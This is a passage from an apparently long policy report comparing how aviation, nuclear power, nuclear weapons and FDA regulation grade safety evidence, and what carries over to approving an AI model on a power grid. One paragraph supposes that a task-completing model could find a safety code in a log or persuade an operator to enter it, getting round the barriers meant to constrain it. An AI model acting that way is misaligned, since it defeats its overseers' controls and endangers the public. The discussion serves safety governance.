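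Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that this classification depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had checked the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. But it had not simulated a faulty sensor, which in the accidents also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem to solve than the crews who died.

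The regulator tolerates major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones, and it allows a single fault to cause a major failure. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its October 2019 final report that a more severe classification should have ruled out relying on one sensor.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. An early version could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, but in 2016 Boeing extended the function to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The Indonesian investigators found that the simulator tests used to set the hazard class had never included the full 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change and that key FAA certification engineers had not known about it.

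Boeing had a warning in 2012. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator that year, and had called the result "catastrophic".

The MCAS software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes met its requirements, so better programming would not have prevented them. DO-178C calls for checking code against requirements at every level, but here the requirements were wrong. A higher hazard class would have helped earlier, by forcing Boeing to analyse the effects of a false sensor reading and add a second source of data. The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 made a bad reading less likely to cause a dive. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the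 nose up with the control column.

In December 2020 Congress also restricted the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers' staff approve parts of a design. The agency must now check the assumptions about human behaviour for critical design features before it delegates their approval.

An AI adviser's hazard class would depend on the same kind of assumption, that a person will notice and reject a bad recommendation. EASA (2026) warned other aviation authorities in September that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. When the grid operator includes bad recommendations in training exercises, it should therefore also put the faulty data behind them on the staff's own screens. The operator would also have to classify the system again whenever it gave the model more authority, even if the model had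 not changed.

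## How do nuclear regulators and weapons designers grade their safety evidence?

Reactor operators, like aircraft makers, have to show that their equipment is safe before they may use it. Nuclear regulators also want an estimate for the plant as a whole, such as how often its core will melt. Designers of American nuclear weapons have a stricter limit. Since 1968 they have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a warhead's life. Nobody can confirm such figures by waiting for accidents, so regulators and weapons designers have had to find other evidence.

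### How the United States came to estimate reactor risk

Early American rules prescribed features for nuclear plants and required each plant to survive a fixed list of accidents, including a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, even if one safety component failed at the same moment. The rules didn't require an estimate of how likely each accident was.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will occur by multiplying the chances of the events that lead to it. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500. But if 5% of failures come from something that stops both, such as bad fuel, both fail about one time in 700. If staff then fail to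 restore power in time in one case out of ten, this sequence melts the core about once in 140,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of many such sequences to estimate the total for the plant.

The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. It also found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary. In the accident at Three Mile Island two months later, a stuck valve was in effect a small leak, and the operators made it worse. Investigators then urged the NRC to use risk assessment more.

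In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of sudden accidental death, or to their existing risk of dying of cancer. The added risk is then at most about one in 2 million a year for sudden death and one in 500,000 a year for cancer. Deaths are hard to calculate, so the NRC mostly uses two substitute measures: core damage less than once in 10,000 years per reactor, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000 years per reactor. With about 95 reactors, core damage at the maximum rate would happen somewhere in the country roughly once a century. A plant that misses a goal doesn't automatically lose its licence.

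Core damage has been more frequent than the goal. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although the total includes older and very different designs. The same tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. It was larger than the operator had planned for and flooded the backup power.

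The NRC uses risk assessment alongside the prescribed rules. Under 10 CFR 50.69, an optional rule from 2004, an operator sorts equipment by its traditional label and again by how much it contributes to risk:

| | Important in the risk assessment | Not important in the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related under the traditional rules | Class 1: full special requirements for quality, testing and records | Class 3: lighter requirements, with reasonable confidence that the equipment will work |
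| Not safety-related under the traditional rules | Class 2: evidence that the equipment performs as the risk assessment assumes | Class 4: ordinary industrial treatment |

Class 2 is the most relevant class for AI. An AI program that only advises control-room staff would probably not count as safety-related. But if the assessment showed that staff errors account for much of the plant's risk and that staff rely on the program, it would belong in Class 2, and the operator would have to provide evidence for it.

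### British safety cases

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prescribes much less. The operator has to write a safety case for its own plant, and ONR's inspectors challenge it.

The operator must also reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine, this has meant that an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the safety regulator suggested setting that threshold at twice the value of the harm avoided for low risks to the public, and up to ten times for high risks. A precaution that prevents £1 million of expected harm would then be compulsory at a cost of up to £2 million if the risk is low and up to £10 million if it is high. Under a break-even rule, the limit would be £1 million in both cases.

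ONR also has numerical targets. The risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000 a year, and the aim is one in 10 million. Between those two figures, the operator has to argue that further improvements are not reasonably practicable. Below one in 10 million, the operator's duty remains, but inspectors needn't press for more.

British law is unusually explicit in placing the burden of proof on the operator. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an operator charged with failing in this duty must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

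### Grading software and AI in a nuclear plant

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when it detects dangerous conditions. Under the British scheme, designers sort such systems into three classes by how much the plant depends on them. When needed, a Class 1 system may fail between once in 1,000 times and once in 100,000, a Class 2 system up to once in 100, and a Class 3 system up to once in ten.

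British regulators cautiously attach failure rates to systems that contain software, which the aviation standard DO-178C does not do. In a joint position, nuclear regulators from several countries advise extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate has to add a second system that works differently. Sizewell B, for example, has a computerised protection system and another that uses no software.

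As evidence for the computerised system, the developers had to show that they had worked to a high standard, and independent contractors analysed its roughly 100,000 lines of code and compared the compiled program with the original source. Contractors could test a neural network independently, but they could not read it line by line.

American regulators worry most about a software error that disables every channel running the same program. Since 1993 the NRC has expected applicants to analyse the effects of such a failure, and since 2023 it has let them use risk assessment to decide how much protection they need against it.

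Nuclear plants have started using AI for less critical jobs. In November 2024 the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant announced a generative AI tool that searches the plant's documents, a task similar to the grid operator's log job. ONR and Britain's Environment Agency had earlier worked through two trial applications with industry, one for inspecting structures and the other for robots that handle material in confined spaces.

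In joint principles from September 2024, the NRC, ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission suggested judging an AI system by the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. These criteria are close to EASA's two grades. The regulators also acknowledged that it is hard to estimate the probability that an AI component will fail, so the rest of the plant has to stay safe when it does. This is easy to ensure for an AI that searches documents but hard for one that controls equipment directly.

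### What the American overhaul has changed

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and license reactors faster. Much of the revision is still only proposed. The expected dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

| Change | Status | Effect on the evidence |
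|---|---|---|
| Part 53, an optional licensing route | In force since April 2026 | Applicants identify the accidents that matter for their own design |
| Use of earlier government approvals | Final rule issued October 2026 | Applicants may cite approvals of demonstration reactors by the energy or war department |
| Narrower expert review | Direct final rule announced November 2026 | The independent advisory committee concentrates on novel and safety-significant issues |
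| Main licensing package | Proposed July 2026, final rule expected February 2027 | More use of risk assessment, and lighter quality rules for less important equipment |
| Radiation protection | Proposed July 2026, final rule expected February 2027 | Dose limits stay, but operators need not go "as low as is reasonably achievable" |

Under Part 53, the applicant still carries the burden of proof. The rule began in an act of Congress that predates the executive order, and it brings American practice closer to the British safety case. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis by a research group that favours nuclear power, concludes that the rule "does not reduce the burden of proof". Applicants now have to show that their whole argument holds together, using probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or both, instead of showing that they comply with a list written for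 older reactors. The institute complains that the rule never defines how safe is safe enough, so most applicants will probably fall back on the old benchmarks.

The NRC's general standard of proof has not changed, at least on paper. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the 553-page July package keeps the test of "reasonable assurance". The radiation proposal, however, would end the duty to keep reducing doses that are already below the limit. Britain still has a comparable duty, so the two countries would be further apart on this point.

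The largest change may be in who checks the evidence. The NRC says the October rule requires an applicant that cites an earlier approval to explain any differences in design, site or hazards. Under the executive order, however, the NRC should review only new risks, not those another department has already addressed. The July package would let operators use risk assessment to show that a change to their plant needs no prior approval, and would let the NRC stop overseeing some suppliers.

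The NRC's chairman defends the narrower advisory reviews as a way to focus expertise "where it matters most", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Grading scrutiny by stakes in this way is reasonable, provided somebody recognises in advance which issues matter. The applicant may fail to do so, as Boeing did when it classified MCAS.

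### The Walske criteria

Weapons designers have much less experience to draw on than reactor engineers, and a worse accident to prevent. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, describes an early Defense Department study that assumed Americans would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

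By the late 1960s agencies were calculating the odds in different ways. Some gave the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident. Some figures were for one weapon and others for the whole stockpile. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter in a letter. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

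- one in a billion per warhead lifetime, in normal storage and handling;
- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire.

A related requirement covers the conventional explosive that surrounds the nuclear material. If the explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield must again be below one in a million.

The accident limit does not depend on how often bombers crash. In the break-even formula, it limits c, the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe, but not p, the number of failures. This suited weapons designers, who could change the warhead but had no control over how the Air Force flew it. An AI developer who cannot predict how often a model will fail is in a similar position.

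The criteria cover only malfunctioning components, not a president ordering a launch after a false warning. Proposals to apply the same numbers to AI in nuclear command would therefore extend them to a very different kind of failure.

### Supporting a figure that nobody can test

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents in which explosives burned or detonated or radioactive material escaped. None produced a nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 had been fair trials of the same design, which they weren't, they would show only that the chance of a nuclear explosion was below about 9% per accident, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below one in a million would take about 3 million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

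In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. Investigators later found that shorted wires or crew mistakes had sometimes set the same kind of switch to its armed position during flights.

Sandia's engineers also found that they had been wrong about how components behave in fires. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers showed the charred parts to managers and defence officials in what they called the "burned board room".

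Donnell explains why more testing couldn't solve the problem. Destructive tests are very expensive, facilities for some of them don't exist, and no number of tests would cover every possible accident. Designers therefore needed a weapon that would stay safe in accidents they had not thought of. They settled on three principles:

- **Isolation.** Metal barriers keep electricity away from the parts that could start a detonation.
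- **Incompatibility.** The switches through the barrier, known as strong links, open only to a complex signal that is very unlikely to arise in an accident. The weapon doesn't store the signal, and a wrong one locks the switch in its safe position.
- **Inoperability.** A part essential to detonation, the weak link, fails before the barriers do. In a fire, for example, it melts at a lower temperature, and the weapon becomes a dud.

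Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to give way long before the steel around it. The evidence that the weak link will fail early enough is mostly the melting point of a material, which engineers can measure in a laboratory and which doesn't change in an unforeseen accident.

Designers reach the figure of one in a million by combining two subsystems that each fail no more than one time in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates. Wolfgang notes that verifying a single system to that level would take more test parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two subsystems fail independently. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the first subsystem fails, the same cause also defeats the second. The combined chance of failure is then about one in 91,000,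 which is 11 times the limit. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design gets more complex, and the assumption of independence seems the weakest part of the claim.

Donnell places the burden of proof on weapons designers, who have "the sole responsibility" to prove a design safe, while everyone else challenges them. Change was still slow. The military had resisted extra safety switches since the 1950s because each was another part that could stop a weapon from working when wanted, and by 1990 only half the stockpile had the new safety features.

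### What carries over to AI

Reactor risk assessment doesn't transfer easily to AI. The estimated failure rate for a diesel generator is believable because operators start their generators regularly and record each failure, and because the machines change little from month to month. A language model has no such record in a new job, and a vendor's update may make its old record irrelevant. Engineers can also calculate how fast a reactor core heats up after the pumps stop, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of what a language model will do with an unfamiliar input.

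The weapons approach carries over better because it doesn't need a failure rate for the complicated part of the system. The grid operator could keep its switching model physically separate from the protective relays. It could require a code for the most dangerous commands and deny the model access to that code. A hardware timer could disconnect the model if it sent commands too quickly. Most of the safety argument would then rest on the relays, the code lock and the timer, which engineers know how to test.

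Applying this approach to AI raises two difficulties. First, the barriers in a warhead guard against accidents such as fires, but a model trained to complete tasks might find the right code in a log or persuade an operator to enter it, so the barriers would have to withstand something closer to an intruder. Second, a warhead that no longer works is safe, but a power grid still has to be run after the AI is disconnected. The grid's operator would have to show that staff can take over within the time available.

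*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. It sorts them into four areas: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are fairly new and the most relevant here. They generally recommend that AI developers set risk thresholds in advance, and some recommend a single outside regulator with technical expertise. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that certain risks stay below a set level. Hatz finds researchers on domestic regulation "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks, although they accept that AI's opacity will require changes.

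Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons point out that AI is general-purpose software, largely in private hands and hard to monitor, while nuclear weapons are a specific technology that depends on scarce physical materials. Hatz replies that, despite these differences, the comparison can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

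Ideas such as affirmative safety seem to transfer to AI, because they only determine who must supply the evidence. The case for transferring the numerical limits is less convincing. A regulator could write "one in a million" into an AI rule, but a warhead designer can support that figure with melting points and separate barriers. An AI developer with neither would have to estimate the failure rate of the model itself, the kind of estimate weapons designers arranged to avoid.

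## What does drug and device approval ask developers to prove?

Drug companies can't rely on known physical properties the way warhead designers rely on melting points, because nobody can tell from a molecule's structure alone whether it will help or harm patients. They have to test it on people. Proposals to make AI developers seek approval before release often take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model, mainly because it keeps a new drug off the market until the maker has produced evidence from these tests.

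### How the burden of proof moved to drug companies

In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety, but a company could start selling a drug after 60 days if the agency didn't object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress changed the law so that a company has to wait for approval and show both that its drug is safe and that it works.

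The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. A study needs a control group because some patients recover without treatment and others feel better because they expect to. According to FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, a drug with greater risks may need "a greater magnitude and certainty of benefit". Drug regulators therefore weigh benefit against risk, while aviation's failure-rate limits don't take benefit into account.

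### Trial phases

After laboratory and animal tests, a company applies to try the drug on people. The company may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so the old default still applies at this stage, when few people are at risk. The later stages expose more people, and each depends on the results of the one before.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
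| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat a placebo or the existing treatment? |
| After approval | Everyone who is prescribed it | Does it cause rare or delayed harm? |

Phase 3 trials can still miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the company can be 95% confident only that the reaction affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Regulators have asked for much more evidence when the recipients are healthy. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew its rotavirus vaccine after it caused bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. The next two rotavirus vaccines each went through a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

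The grid operator could expand its switching model's use in similar steps, starting with one breaker. But a bad drug in Phase 1 can usually harm only the volunteers, while one wrong command at a major substation could black out a region. Limiting the trial to a single site therefore wouldn't be enough. The operator would also have to choose the first breaker by how much damage the model could do there.

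### One trial or two

The FDA usually accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck. The chance that it will pass two independent trials by luck is one in 1,600. The consumer group Public Citizen explains that for decades the agency generally read the 1962 law as requiring two trials. In 1997, however, Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which might be trials of a similar drug or a well-understood account of how the drug acts on the disease.

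In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the default, though the law hasn't changed. The June draft guide gives the details. It was still a draft in August, and comments closed on September 22.

A second trial adds more when fewer of the drugs being tested are likely to work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects 90% of those that do. After one trial, 90 good drugs pass along with about 23 useless ones, so a fifth of the successes are false. After two trials, 81 good drugs pass and probably at most one useless one. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, fewer than 3% of the successes after a single trial would be false. The draft therefore suggests a stricter threshold for a single trial when there is little prior reason to expect the drug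 to work.

A second trial is also less useful if it repeats the first one's mistakes. The FDA notes that two identical trials can share a hidden bias, and that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive. A vendor who runs an AI model through the same simulator twice would have the same common-cause problem.

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial, though the company would still have to prove that its drug works. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy. Patricia Zettler, a specialist in FDA law, told STAT that critics already thought the agency relied on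 single trials too often. AJMC points out that the change will mostly affect drugs for common diseases, because many drugs for cancer and rare diseases already needed only one trial. An ineffective drug for a common disease would also reach more people.

### Medical devices and clearance by similarity

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk:

| Class | Example | Usual evidence before sale |
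|---|---|---|
| I | Bandage | None for most devices, though general manufacturing rules apply |
| II | Infusion pump | Evidence that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
| III | Replacement heart valve | Evidence that the device itself is safe and effective |

The Class II route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law. The maker still carries the burden of proof, but it has to prove that its device is similar to an earlier device, and laboratory tests are often enough to do so. The earlier device may itself have reached the market by resembling an older one.

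The ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup, reached American patients this way. Metal-on-metal hips were officially Class III, but Congress had let device types from before 1976 keep using clearance until the FDA required full approval, which it didn't do for these hips until 2016. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cup components. The British registry of joint replacements found that surgeons had to replace about 13% of ASR XL hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

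DePuy also made a version for resurfacing the hip joint. The FDA treated resurfacing as a new technique, so this version needed full approval, and the agency asked for a clinical study. It never reached the US market. American surgeons could implant only the other version, which had gone through a weaker check.

Weak evidence can accumulate because each new device is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose each new hip implant fails 10% more often than the one before, a difference too small for a laboratory test to reveal. After 15 generations the failure rate is about four times the original, though every device was "similar" to the one before it. A new device can also combine the cup from one earlier device with the ball from another, even if nobody has studied the two together in patients.

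An AI vendor that tests each update only against the previous version could drift in the same way. The grid operator can prevent this by keeping a fixed set of simulated storms and comparing every version with the original limit. The FDA has moved some way towards this for AI in medical devices. Since December 2024, its guidance has let makers agree in advance which updates they may make and which tests each must pass.

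Redberg, a cardiologist, warned in a UCSF article (2013) that even full approval of a Class III device, the highest class, doesn't always involve a randomised trial. Approval sets a stricter standard than clearance, but the evidence can still be weaker than for a drug.

### When a deadlier disease lowers the bar

The FDA accepts more uncertainty about drugs for life-threatening diseases, especially when patients have no good alternative. Delay harms these patients more, and many of them tell the agency they would accept less certainty to get access earlier.

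Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how far the threshold should move. Their model, which Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out in a working paper of the same title, compares the harm to health, rather than the financial cost, of two mistakes: approving a useless drug that has side effects, and rejecting one that works. They calculated each disease's severity by adding deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was, and dividing the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They used 0.07 throughout for the side effects of a useless drug.

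They also counted harm during the trial. A larger trial exposes more people to a drug that may be useless, and it delays an effective drug for everyone else. Assuming a 50% chance that the drug works, they looked for the trial size and the threshold that together minimised the expected harm. For a trial of a given size, the drug should pass if its test score is above

z = d/2 − ln(r)/d

Here d is the average score of an effective drug, while a useless drug averages zero. The ratio r is the harm from rejecting a good drug divided by the harm from approving a useless one. If the harms are equal, r is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the pass mark falls halfway between the two averages. The usual pass mark is 1.96. For pancreatic cancer, r is about 10 and d about 2.8, which gives a pass mark of about 0.6. For prostate cancer, r is about 0.7 and d about 4.3, which gives about 2.25.

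| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Acceptable chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

These figures come from the working paper. The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the FDA's standard 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

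The direction of the result is more convincing than the exact numbers. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the acceptable error rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and a useless drug would pass more often than not. For breast cancer, the working paper sets a threshold of about 1.4%, stricter than the FDA's. A rival model by Bravo, Corcoran and Long sets it at 4.6%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent*. The two models therefore differ even on whether the present rule is too strict or too loose for breast cancer drugs.

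A more severe untreated disease lowers the standard a drug must meet, but more severe side effects raise it, so the comparison doesn't justify a lower standard for a more dangerous connection. For the grid operator, blackouts that happen under human control correspond to the disease and loosen the break-even limit, while blackouts the AI would cause correspond to the side effects and tighten it. Dying patients also take the drug's risk themselves, whereas most people who would lose power have no say in the decision.

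### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The standard of proof is officially the same, because the company still needs substantial evidence, but the evidence can show an effect on the surrogate rather than a direct benefit to patients. In return for early approval, the company normally has to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

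Accelerated approval has a mixed record. In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29 of the 46. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

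Withdrawing an approved drug can be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Schneider (2023) reports in *Experts: FDA has legal authority to require greater postmarket safeguards* that some health policy experts want similar follow-up for any drug whose benefit is uncertain.

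For an AI on the grid, a simulator score is a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome the public cares about, which is fewer blackouts. A regulator could allow a provisional connection based on that score, but it should first settle what live evidence the vendor must produce, by when, and who will disconnect the model if the evidence doesn't arrive. Disconnecting it may be hard by then, because the operator may have reassigned the staff who used to do the job.

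### The FDA's draft framework for AI

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a way to grade the evidence for AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA would assess each model for a particular job, or "context of use".

The company first states the question that the model will help to answer and what part the model will play. It then assesses the model's risk. The law firm Troutman (2025) explains that this risk has two components. "Model influence" is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how bad the result of a wrong output would be. The higher either one is, the more oversight is needed. Next, the company writes a plan for showing that the model is credible enough and carries it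 out, preferably after discussing it with the FDA. Finally, it reports whether the evidence was adequate.

In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which people in a drug trial are at risk of a dangerous reaction. Those it rates as low-risk go home, and the others stay in hospital. The FDA rates the model's influence as high because nothing else affects the choice, according to BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement*. The consequence of an error is also high, since someone wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment. If a doctor independently examined everyone before they left, the model's influence would be lower and developers would need less evidence.

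This is close to grading by coupling, since influence covers much of what authority and independent safeguards cover for the grid operator's model. But the two components leave out how quickly an error takes effect and how many sites run the same model, and both matter more on a grid than in a single drug trial. A company could also understate a model's influence by pointing to a human reviewer who nearly always agrees with it.

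The framework is not binding. It was still a draft in July 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have finalized it since. Leadership turnover has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* Commenters had asked the FDA to say more about generative AI and about how responsibility is divided between the AI vendor and the drug company, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*. A utility that buys a model would face the same question about responsibility, because the vendor knows how it trained the model and the utility knows how its control room uses it. Putting the burden of proof on whoever applies for the connection would at least give the utility a reason to demand the vendor's records before signing a contract.

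### An "FDA for AI"

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on the developer running a minimum set of experiments. They conclude that simply copying the system would work poorly for the most advanced AI models, for four reasons.

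The regulated product is hard to define when it is an AI model. A pill is the same chemical in every pharmacy, but a customer can retrain a model, give it new instructions or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear which of these changes makes it a new product. The possible harms are also too poorly understood for anyone to put probabilities on them, whereas researchers running a drug trial can at least count deaths and recoveries. Harm from AI may spread well beyond the user. Several organisations may build, adapt and run a system together, so there may be no single maker to hold responsible.

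Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI. They expect regulators to learn from other AI rules and from better testing methods, which could overcome some of these difficulties.

One alternative in the current disputes over AI licensing is to approve a connection instead of a model. This would help with the first difficulty, because the approval would cover something much narrower, such as one version of a model opening specified breakers behind specified relays. The FDA similarly approves a drug for the uses on its label. But American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and they often do. In the same way, a control room could start taking advice from a model approved only to summarise logs, without any software change for an inspector to notice.

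## How much can testing prove about rare AI failures?

A regulator who approves one connection at a time still needs evidence that the model will rarely fail in that job. A long run of trials without a failure is the obvious evidence, but it proves less than people tend to expect, as a short calculation shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

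(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n. This "rule of three" is why 3,000 clean recommendations, or 3,000 patients without a reaction, support a limit of one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The same rule works for running time. After T years without a failure, the limit is 3/T failures a year.

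| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free system-years needed | Calendar time with 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 3 | 11 days |
| Once in 100 years | 300 | 3 years |
| Once in 10,000 years | 30,000 | 300 years |
| Once in a billion hours | 342,000 | 3,400 years |

The grid operator's switching model was allowed at most one failure in 100 years, so it needs 300 system-years without a failure to support the claim that it meets that limit. A hundred substations could accumulate those in three years, but only if their results are independent. They may not be, because a heat wave that strains all hundred at once is closer to one trial than to a hundred.

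One failure during the test raises the required testing from 300 years to about 474. A model that barely meets the limit has a 5% chance of completing 300 years without a failure. A model would have to fail less than once in 2,800 years to have a 90% chance, so the test would reject many acceptable models.

### One failure in a billion

In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies side by side would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

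Testing still takes too long when developers repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure rates of one program as its developers removed six bugs. By that curve, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

They allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 days for one that receives one a month. They warned that systems with few inputs usually take longer to run, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

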